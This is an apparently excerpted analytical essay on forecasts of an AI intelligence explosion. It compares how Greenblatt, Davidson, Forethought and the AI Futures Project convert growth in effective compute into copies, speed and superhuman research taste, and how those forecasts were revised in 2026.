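Lukas Finnveden objected that the true uncertainty is wider. He saw no strong reason to consider 14 OOMs extreme, given how little anyone knows about the limits of technology, and pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started far behind what evolution had achieved. He suggested comparing energy use, where the brain appears to be only about six OOMs from a basic physical limit on conventional computing. But a limit on energy per operation doesn't determine how much a system can learn from each operation. Another critic asked why a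 better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 3 million. Davidson agreed that this estimate was especially ungrounded, since it covered every improvement nobody had thought of.

The historical record supports neither side very well. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or nearly 3 orders of magnitude. Davidson had treated gains of this size as a reason to doubt much larger ones. Finnveden answered that they measure how little compute developers need to reach a fixed level of ability, while Forethought's limit is about how much ability developers can get from a fixed amount of compute. There may be much more room for the second kind of gain, and Davidson conceded that this weakened his argument.

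Effective limits on software mainly reduce total progress, and slow it only as software gets close to them. How gradually they slow it is also a guess. In Forethought's simulation, r falls steadily, so with the middle input values progress stops accelerating after 1.8 orders of magnitude. If r stayed at 1.2 until the last order of magnitude, progress would accelerate for about 10. Returns could also collapse much earlier. For instance, if later improvements needed enormous experiments, a shortage of compute would end the growth long before software reached its limits.

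### Training runs and data

Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every new generation of AI needed its own three-month run, there would be only four generations a year, and each would have to be about 32 times as efficient as the last for software to gain 6 orders of magnitude in a year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects the most rapid growth to end when developers can't further shorten the generation time, which is the time from one generation to the next.

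Long training runs mostly slow growth rather than stop it, since the improvements still arrive later. Developers can shorten the runs, but with a fixed stock of chips this uses up some of their efficiency gains. Cutting a three-month run to 11 days, for example, leaves an eighth of the compute, a reduction of 0.9 orders of magnitude. In one version of Forethought's simulation, developers halve the length of training each time progress doubles in speed, and this uses up about one in every six doublings of software. The results hardly change, but this version assumes that runs can keep getting shorter. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

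A shortage of data could reduce both the speed of growth and the total amount. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that surpass them. Forethought counts data as software, so its simulation implicitly assumes that AIs will find or create the data they need. Davidson has called the lack of careful thought about data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He also thinks internet text is poorly suited to teaching practical skills, so AIs might do better if they designed their own training material.

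How much this matters will probably differ between fields. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem, check the answer automatically and learn from the result, and AI research has some of the same advantages. Biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. Rapid progress in narrow capabilities could raise effective compute by several orders of magnitude while ability in slower fields improved much less.

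## What would each order of magnitude buy beyond human level?

We can't determine how capable the resulting AI would be just from how many orders of magnitude effective compute grows by. Davidson's 2023 model treats better software as equivalent to more AIs of the same quality, but real developers could use it in other ways.

### Copies, speed and quality

Suppose a new algorithm makes AI ten times as efficient. A company could then run ten times as many copies of its current system, make each copy think faster, or train a better system with the same number of operations as before.

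A company would probably use some of the gain to train a better system and some to run more copies. For language models, ten times the training compute means each copy takes only about three times as much compute to run. If the new algorithm makes both training and running ten times as efficient, the company can therefore train the better system and still run about three times as many copies as before.

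In a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that once AI research is fully automated, each order of magnitude of effective compute gives three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. A 20-fold improvement in rank would be moving from the 1,000th best software engineer in the world to the 50th best. He also gives a version that uses a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability instead of the improvement in rank.

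Greenblatt doesn't claim this split is the best one, but a company that put everything into quality might not gain much more. He guesses it would gain 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations per order of magnitude, because many discoveries make AI cheaper or faster without making it smarter. Some work also divides easily among many copies, and a company trying to fit several generations of AI into one year needs short training runs, which favour smaller and faster systems.

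Genewein and colleagues list other advantages over people that grow with compute but fall outside the three categories, including larger working memory, faster reading and the ability to pass everything one copy learns to all the others. Human researchers can't pass on everything they learn, so a count of "researcher equivalents" may undervalue a large group of AIs.

### Six orders of magnitude, step by step

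Greenblatt applies his rate to his forecast of 6 OOMs, starting from his 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed. He gets the 50 by multiplying four guesses: 3 for working around the clock without tiring, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for switching between quick and careful thought. The product is 60, which he rounds down. At the start, each copy is about as good as the tenth best human AI researcher, and perhaps as good as the 100th best person in similar professions.

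Six orders of magnitude multiply the number of copies by 3⁶, or 729, and their speed by 1.25⁶, or 3.8. Greenblatt rounds these to 1,000 and 4.

| | At full automation | After 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Total labour | 1 million researchers | 4 billion researchers |
| Ability in AI research | 0.5 standard deviations below the best human | 6.7 above |
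| Ability in other research | 1 standard deviation below the best human | 6.2 above |

Without rounding, 14.6 million copies would run at 191 times human speed and do the work of 2.8 billion researchers. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the exchange rate.

At 200 times human speed, a copy does a year of thinking in less than two days. Greenblatt expects such a workforce to outcompete humanity wherever cognitive work is the main constraint. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that within a year it could achieve technological progress as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing, the hypothetical ability to build things atom by atom. He says he is very uncertain and might change his mind considerably.

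The total of 4 billion matters less than it appears to. Human organisations gain from size partly because their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical AIs would gain. They still find it hard to argue that millions or billions of very fast human-level AIs would fall short of superintelligence. In Greenblatt's example, each copy is also far better than any person, though by how much depends heavily on which scale he uses.

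### Why rank and standard deviations diverge

Rank can't measure further improvement once an AI is better than everyone, so Greenblatt extends it by imagining additional Earths, each with its own population of professionals. An AI ten times better in rank than the best person on Earth would match the best person across ten Earths.

A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is. Greenblatt assumes that ability within a profession follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. In a profession of 2 million people, the median person ranks one millionth. Someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and at two, three and four standard deviations the ranks are about 50,000th, 2,700th and 63rd. Someone five standard deviations above the median would be slightly better than the best person in the profession. The first step improves rank about threefold, and the last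 improves it more than 100-fold.

So a fixed gain of 1.2 standard deviations per OOM produces larger and larger jumps in rank. Under the normal distribution, it matches the 20-fold rate for someone about 1.5 standard deviations above the median, in the top 7 percent of the profession. For an AI already as good as the best human, one more OOM improves its rank by a factor of about 1,000. The next table follows an AI that starts level with the 100th best person in the field on the rank scale, or four standard deviations above the median on the standard deviation scale.

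| OOMs gained | Rank scale | Standard deviations above the median | Equivalent rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5th best on Earth | 5.2 | Best of 5 Earths |
| 2 | Best of 4 Earths | 6.4 | Best of 6,400 |
| 3 | Best of 80 | 7.6 | Best of 34 million |
| 4 | Best of 1,600 | 8.8 | Best of 730 billion |
| 6 | Best of 640,000 | 11.2 | Best of about 2 × 10²² |

In mathematical terms, if x is the number of OOMs and a is a constant, the share of people who are better than the AI falls roughly as follows:

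rank scale: 10^(−ax)

standard deviation scale: 10^(−(ax)²)

If some amount of progress leaves one person in 1,000 ahead of the AI, twice as much progress leaves one in a million ahead on the first scale and one in a trillion on the second.

Greenblatt thinks the rank scale is probably more accurate near the top of the human range, where AI has historically moved more slowly than the standard deviation scale implies. Above that range, he prefers standard deviations because of evidence from Go. He estimates that the best Go program trainable today with 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where programs first beat the best human, and he is confident it would beat the best player from a billion Earths. Reaching that player's level would take almost 7 OOMs on the rank scale.

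Neither scale should be taken literally this far out. Human ability probably reaches its biological limit at 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, so no number of Earths would contain a person at 11. Greenblatt assumes that whatever makes some people more able than others can keep increasing in AI past the human limit.

The standard deviation is also partly a convention. Makers of IQ tests adjust the scores to follow a normal distribution, so the step from 100 to 115 may not represent the same improvement in ability as the step from 130 to 145. The meaning of a step far above every human score is even less clear.

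### Where the rate comes from

Greenblatt bases his estimate of 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude mainly on AI systems from 2022 to 2025, which suggest a rate of about 1. He goes slightly higher because evidence from brains and Go suggests a rate several times that.

Greenblatt first compared two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams designed for people, converting each model's percentile into standard deviations. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, a university entrance exam, 1.2 higher on the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. He puts the overall gain at about 1 standard deviation for an increase in effective compute of 1 to 1.5 OOMs, or 0.7 to 1 standard deviations per OOM. The compute figures are estimates from outside OpenAI. SAT takers are also more varied than the members of a single profession, so one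 standard deviation among them probably covers a larger difference in ability.

OpenAI's later reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 give a similar result. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, and on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American students, each was about one standard deviation better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds it plausible that the step from o1-preview to o1 was about as large. This may understate the rate, because the extra compute went into reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. Scaling up every stage of training in the best proportions might have produced a larger gain. All these models have since fallen well behind the frontier. The comparisons also cover only abilities within the human range, so they can't show whether the rate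 holds above it.

Data on human brain size suggest a much higher rate. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, or about 12 percent larger by volume, scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. It takes about 20 such increases to make a brain ten times as large. If training compute is proportional to brain size, each OOM therefore adds 20 × 0.3, or 6 standard deviations. But an AI company that trains with ten times the compute usually makes the model only about three times as large and uses the rest to train on more data. If a tenfold larger brain corresponds to a tenfold larger model, it represents two OOMs of compute, and the rate falls to 3 standard deviations per OOM.

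The calculation could overstate or understate the gain from size. Ageing shrinks brains and lowers scores, and healthier genes may increase both, so size may not cause all of the 0.3. But people with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from, whereas developers can increase data along with model size. The calculation also extends the trend to a brain ten times normal size, when even a brain four standard deviations above average is only about 60 percent larger than normal.

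AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself, was roughly as good as the 1,000th best human after 15 hours of a training run and somewhat better than the best human after 40. It gained perhaps 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, or about 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude. But timing a single run can overstate the rate of progress, because a developer who wanted only the weaker system would have trained it differently. The larger final version of AlphaGo Zero seemingly needed more compute to reach the same two levels. Greenblatt suspects that the rate would be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search through possible moves while playing.

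Davidson's older figures for Go also support a lower rate. At 300 to 700 rating points per doubling of compute, the same 1,600-point gain would take 0.7 to 1.6 OOMs, which works out to 1.2 to 2.8 standard deviations per OOM.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per OOM | Gain over 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | 0.7 to 1 | 4 to 6 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in contests | About 1 | About 6 |
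| Greenblatt's rate | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 12 to 24 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 12 to 36 |

If AI started one standard deviation below the best human, 6 OOMs would put it three above at the lowest rate and 35 above at the highest, which is too far for the comparison with people to mean anything. Greenblatt gives most weight to the evidence from language models because he expects automated research to continue their trend, at least at first. This is reasonable, but his central estimate therefore relies on a few exam and contest results from models weaker than the ones he wants to forecast.

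He also offers a method that doesn't use OOMs. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the company's best few researchers. Five more years of progress at the same rate would add 2.5 such gaps. If the median employee is 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field and the best few researchers are 4.5 above it, each gap is 3 standard deviations, and the total gain is 7.5.

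This is close to the 7.2 from the exchange rate, but it doesn't independently confirm that figure, because the two-year crossing time is hypothetical. The crossing time also needs correcting if AI was already speeding up research. In another of Greenblatt's examples, AI crosses the gap in one calendar year while progress runs at three times its normal speed. The gap then equals three years of progress at normal speed, so five such years cover only 1.7 gaps, or 5 standard deviations. The method will become more useful once AI has crossed this range and researchers can measure how long it took.

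### How much better research would go

We still have to convert a gain in standard deviations into results. For AI research, Davidson's 2025 simulation of a software intelligence explosion implies that ten times the effective training compute produces researchers good enough to make progress four times as fast. He later derived the figure another way and got only 2.2 times per tenfold increase. That derivation combined the surveyed researchers' guess that a staff of only top researchers would make progress six times as fast with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates weaker experts from stronger ones.

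Over 6 OOMs, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, the first rate makes research about 4,100 times as fast and the second about 110 times. The choice of rate also affects whether a company should use an OOM for more researchers or better ones. In Davidson's simulation, having ten times as many researchers roughly doubles the speed of progress. Better researchers are a much better use of the OOM if they quadruple that speed, but only slightly better if they multiply it by 2.2. Greenblatt's 2.2 is somewhat low for this comparison, because it assumes that part of each OOM goes to copies and speed rather than all of it to quality.

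Davidson models superhuman quality by extending a trend. For example, suppose a researcher who is one standard deviation better is worth three average ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He would then assume that every further standard deviation also multiplies the speed by 1.5. The equations represent this as an extremely large number of average researchers. Davidson accepts that so many average people could not match one genius, but he also assumes that adding researchers never stops helping. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel, which they will if further gains in quality keep helping as much as earlier ones did.

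Each order of magnitude might help more beyond human level than below it. The first system to surpass every person would make many discoveries that are easy for it but that nobody else has been able to make. A good human researcher, by contrast, competes with others who can have the same ideas. Davidson found this argument interesting and suggested looking for the effect among people by checking whether the gap between the best researcher and the tenth best matters more than gaps further down.

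They might also help less. Greenblatt notes that the best researchers at AI companies seem far more productive than the median researcher, so returns to ability are high at least up to the top of the human range. But six standard deviations above the best person is a bigger gap than the one between the median and the best, and returns could fall sharply soon after AI passes the human range.

### Does an OOM keep its meaning?

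All these rates depend on an OOM of effective compute being a fixed amount of progress, which is doubtful given how effective compute is defined. If an old algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the new algorithm multiplies effective compute by f. Davidson's formula assumes that f is the same at every scale, which his reviewer had questioned.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption on small language models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Their measure was loss, the error a model makes when predicting text, above an estimated floor of 1.9 that no model can get below. To get within 3.4 of the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much.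 Their fitted curves are:

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The gap widens with scale because the exponents differ. Each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold, the LSTM's must rise about 24-fold to match it. If the curves continued to hold, training a transformer with a million times more physical compute would count as 6 OOMs of progress measured in transformer compute and about 8.3 measured in LSTM compute.

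Measured rates of progress depend on the reference model in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same improvement, mixture of experts. The algorithmic advantage of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when they are compared with ordinary transformers. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the reference could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress indefinitely, even if nobody invented anything new.

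The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so extrapolating the results to frontier models is risky. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations they studied multiplied efficiency 3,360-fold by 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, that total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Assuming a constant factor is simpler, but that doesn't make it safer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a four- to eightfold yearly gain in efficiency for two families of Llama models, but it relies on the same assumption because the data were too sparse to test it.

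Separate improvements may not multiply either. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of each innovation on its own. Multiplied together, these effects implied a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the combined innovations produced a 7.9-fold gain. Adding up the OOMs from many separate discoveries can therefore exaggerate the total.

Effective compute fails as a unit if the old method stops improving. If an LSTM could never get below a certain loss and a transformer could, the transformer's effective compute in LSTM terms would be undefined, or informally infinite. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, describes a related case in which the LSTM's loss curve has become nearly flat. Switching to transformers might then count as a millionfold gain in effective compute even if the resulting system were only slightly better.

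This matters most above human level, where a major advance may do something that earlier methods could not do with any amount of compute. A new method could also make additional compute far more useful. If each doubling of compute helped as much as a thousandfold increase does today, a company that used ten times more compute would gain 10 OOMs measured by the compute today's methods would need, but 1 OOM measured by the compute it added. Greenblatt's rate comes from models built with broadly similar methods, and it isn't clear whether it should be applied to the 10 or the 1.

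Forecasters must also choose what counts as matching performance. Larsen quotes an Anthropic definition that tracks capabilities such as loss on a set of test texts. But letting a model reason step by step before it answers can greatly improve its work without changing its loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, similarly notes that loss from the first stage of training doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Better reinforcement learning could therefore make a model much better at science or programming without adding to its effective compute. Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly, which avoids the hypothetical comparison with older methods. But benchmarks can't measure further improvement once a system gets everything right.

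### Linear or exponential growth in ability

Even if the unit held up, exponential growth in effective compute wouldn't guarantee exponential growth in ability. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes and consider either possible, along with anything in between. At one extreme, each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, so growing compute tenfold a year produces only linear improvement. At the other, ability is proportional to compute, so it also grows tenfold a year.

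They find some support for both. AI systems have been reaching the maximum scores on many benchmarks faster in recent years, which suggests that ability has grown faster than linearly over time. In theory, though, returns to compute could be much lower. Mathematicians can define an ideal agent that would perform best on average across every task a computer can represent. No computer could run it, but simple programs can approximate it by brute force, and they need rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal improvement. Chess programs avoid this problem by learning which moves are worth examining instead of examining more of them. How much ability a given amount of compute produces therefore depends on how well the algorithms use it.

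Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. With Greenblatt's rate and one OOM a year, AI improves by 1.2 standard deviations every year, which is linear. With Davidson's two rates, three years of progress at that pace would make research between 11 and 64 times as fast, which is exponential. Both descriptions could be true of the same system. Standard deviations are more useful for judging whether AI could solve a problem no person has solved, and the research multiplier is more useful for predicting how soon the next system will arrive.

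Some tasks would improve little on either scale. A weather forecaster six standard deviations better than the best meteorologist would still rely on imprecise measurements of the atmosphere, and small errors in those measurements grow until they ruin any long-range forecast.

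## How do forecasts with superhuman milestones measure progress past full automation?

Greenblatt first forecasts the growth in effective compute, then converts it into superhuman ability. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, does both in one simulation. At each step it calculates AI's research taste, which is its skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Better taste speeds up software research, which raises effective compute, which improves taste again. Forethought's simulation instead counts better AI as extra parallel workers, a unit the AI Futures team considers much less natural.

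### The five milestones

Taste can keep rising after AI has automated all research, so the team could define milestones beyond that point.

| Milestone | Definition | Test used in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company | With 5 percent of the company's compute, AIs alone would be as productive as its human coders without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can fully automate AI research, making all human researchers obsolete | Is an Automated Coder and, with 1 percent of the compute, has taste as good as a staff who all match the company's top researcher |
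| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Is ahead of the company's top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers | Same compute budgets, with the gap measured in standard deviations |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the US |
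| Artificial Superintelligence | Is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could do the same 95 percent of jobs at that level |

Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is close to Davidson's AGI, but it has to match top experts instead of ordinary professionals. It needs only enough chips to do any tenth of jobs with half of the country's AI compute, not enough to do every job at once. Only the two superintelligence milestones measure how far AI exceeds human ability.

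The team measures that distance by imagining researchers from parallel Earths, much as Greenblatt does, and converting the AI's percentile among them to standard deviations above the median. In the model, the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 standard deviations. A Superintelligent AI Researcher must be 6.2 standard deviations higher, at 9.3.

For other professions, the "median professional" is the person who would be at the median if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job. This keeps the standard for superintelligence from depending on how selective each profession is.

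### From automated coding to faster research

The model's first stage ends at the Automated Coder milestone. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises. By default, the curve levels off at 105 percent instead of 100, so the share reaches 100 percent at a finite level of compute. The December version estimated that level by extrapolating METR's time horizon and guessing the length of task an Automated Coder must be able to complete.

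More coding labour lets a company run experiments faster, but a hundred times as many coders working in parallel count as roughly ten times as much labour, and coders can't fully replace the compute that experiments use. The team's 90 percent interval for research speed with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200 times the normal speed.

The second stage lasts until AI's taste matches that of the top human researcher, and the third covers everything after that. The same equations apply throughout:

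research effort = taste × rate of experiments

growth rate of software = research effort × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. While people still work alongside AI, the company's taste is the average across its remaining researchers. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so it changes this average little at the start and much more once everyone is using AI's judgement.

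### How added compute raises taste

The model assumes that human research taste is lognormally distributed, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The median researcher at the company has a taste of 1. The top researcher has a taste of 3.7, and so gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. The top researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the factor is about 1.53 per standard deviation.

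AI's taste, measured in these standard deviations, rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Under the central inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, taste itself is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.248. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore multiplies taste by 10^0.248, or 1.77, and adds about 1.35 standard deviations, slightly more than Greenblatt's 1.2.

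Suppose AI has just matched the top researcher and the company's effective compute then grows tenfold. AI moves from 3.1 to 4.4 standard deviations above the median, and its taste rises from 3.7 to 6.5. If it runs experiments at the same rate, its research effort rises by 77 percent.

Whether software progress speeds up depends on how the company got the extra OOM. If it used ten times as many chips for training, just as many easy ideas remain, so progress becomes 1.77 times as fast. If it found better algorithms, it has also used up some of the easy ideas. Lifland's central value for β is 0.315, so a tenfold improvement in software makes further progress 10^0.315, or 2.07, times harder. Dividing 1.77 by 2.07 gives 0.86, so progress is 14 percent slower despite the better taste.

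| OOMs gained | Standard deviations above the median | Taste | Speed of progress if the gain came from chips | Speed if it came from software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 12 | 3.1 | 0.73 |
| 4.6 | 9.3 | 51 | 14 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 11 | 114 | 31 | 0.40 |

The row at 4.6 OOMs is the Superintelligent AI Researcher. The table leaves out the extra experiments that more chips would allow. It also omits the model's upper limits on taste, which slow progress somewhat.

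If m is the number of times taste doubles per doubling of effective compute, the last column follows a rule much like the one for the simple software loop:

next doubling time of taste = last doubling time × 2^(β/m − 1)

The ratio m/β corresponds to r. At Lifland's central values it is 0.79, so each doubling of taste takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. When m is larger than β, the doublings get shorter, which the team calls a taste-only singularity. This happened in 38 percent of the simulations with Lifland's inputs.

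### How long the steps take

With those inputs, the median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence is about five years. The simulated takeoffs range from ones that finish a few months after the Superhuman AI Researcher to ones that stall until the company gets more compute. Many runs without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence quickly because the company's stock of chips keeps growing.

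Lifland's own forecast is faster than his model's. His median is two years, and Kokotajlo's is a year and a half.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| Under 3 years | 43 percent | 60 percent |

Lifland more than halves the model's median, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, manufacturing them and expanding the economy. Lifland also expects companies with abundant AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments. These corrections are sensible, but they come from intuition. Kokotajlo considers the model the best available, though he trusts it less on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff begins.

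### AI 2027's method

The takeoff supplement to AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in April 2025, had no equation linking compute to taste. They divided the human-only time for each step, with compute held fixed, by the speed-up from AI. To do this, they estimated how many times faster AI would make the work at each milestone, and assumed that the speed-up grew exponentially in between. If the human-only time is H and the speed-up rises from a to b, the calendar time is:

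H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

The milestones had similar names but stricter requirements. The first, a superhuman coder, had to be 30 times as fast as the company's best coder and cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. The later milestones required the same speed and number of copies.

| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
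| Superhuman to Superintelligent AI Researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The formula gives 0.4 years for the first step, but the simulation included a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. All the steps together represent 118 years of human work and take about nine months. The median for the full sequence was about a year.

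Each of these inputs relied heavily on judgement. To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that researchers would have done 10 years' worth of work by the time AI matched the company's median researcher, and would need to do 5 more for AI to match the best. That multiplies the total by 1.5. Closing a gap twice as large should then multiply the total by 1.5 two more times, raising it from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19.

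The forecasters estimated the speed-up of 25 in three ways. Multiplying a list of separate advantages gave 417, which felt too high to them. Two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24. The first of these started with a speed-up of 7 for researchers who work 30 times as fast but have no more compute. The forecasters multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. They then cut the result by about half because copies share the same blind spots.

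Research taste accounts for the rise from 25 to 250. In the survey of eight researchers, the median answer was that better taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as productive as one of median researchers. Two such gaps multiply to a factor of 3.25², or roughly 10. The supplement therefore already relied on extrapolating human differences in taste beyond the best human.

The last step is the weakest. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* calls the argument for the 95 years impossible to interpret, and the supplement's 80 percent interval for the calendar time runs from 0.01 to more than 100 years. The unit also stops being usable if AI makes discoveries that human civilisation could never have made, because the speed-up over people would then be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to happen eventually and say they aren't sure how to handle it. Measuring taste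 avoids the problem because it doesn't require estimating how long people would take.

The newer model's median takeoff is slower. In AI 2027's model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, compared with 1.2 times in the newer model's median case when only taste improves. AI Futures Project attributes most of this difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which it based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. The newer model's simulations still give a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the older median. Very slow takeoffs are also less likely than before, because the newer model includes growth in compute.

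### The 2026 revisions

The forecasts moved earlier three times in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

A larger revision in August changed how the model dates the Automated Coder. The team now gives most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Extrapolating time horizons or AI company revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods,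 and they say they may have been biased towards their existing views.

Two other changes in August affect what happens after full automation. The model now includes the time a company needs to train a new system before it can use better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, in the model's units, and the ratio between the top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, who published his own inputs for the first time, chose 2.69 and 4.35, while Kokotajlo kept 3 and 4.

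These small differences put the inputs on both sides of the threshold for a taste-only singularity. The next table uses each person's two taste inputs and keeps everything else at Lifland's December values, with no growth in chips, no limits on taste and no delay for training. It assumes software is improving by one OOM a month when AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Taste inputs | Each doubling of taste, compared with the last | OOMs to Superintelligent AI Researcher | Time needed |
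|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 21 percent longer | 4.6 | 6.7 months |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 7 percent longer | 4.2 | 4.8 months |
| Halstead | 8 percent shorter | 3.6 | 3.0 months |
| Kokotajlo | 11 percent shorter | 3.2 | 2.6 months |

Lifland changed his inputs because of P-Zero Research's evaluation of research taste. Halstead reported a preliminary result from the same group that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. A team member confirmed in the discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the evaluation wasn't yet public, so outsiders couldn't check how strongly it supports the new numbers. In the same discussion, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away.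 The respondent called this somewhat concerning.

The November revision was the largest. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. In August, the team had judged overall progress to be 10 to 30 percent slower than in the scenario. All of its members now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had previously given a 50 percent chance of one before 2029.

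Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the AI 2027 schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, so being ahead of the schedule doesn't mean that progress is faster than the team ever expected. METR's estimate is evidence about how much AI helps while people still do research, but much weaker evidence about how taste improves beyond the best human.

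### Objections and replies

Kwa, who built METR's simpler model, warned that a model with as many as 33 parameters can overfit its data. He also objected that a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The team agrees that the model has many parameters but says a few matter much more than the others. The model's website puts those on five main sliders. The August revision largely addressed the complaint about time horizons by giving more weight to coding uplift.

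Kwa's simpler model gives broadly similar dates for automating AI research, so he considers the conclusions about timing fairly robust. But the model leaves out superhuman research taste, so it can't be used to test the conclusions about what happens after automation.

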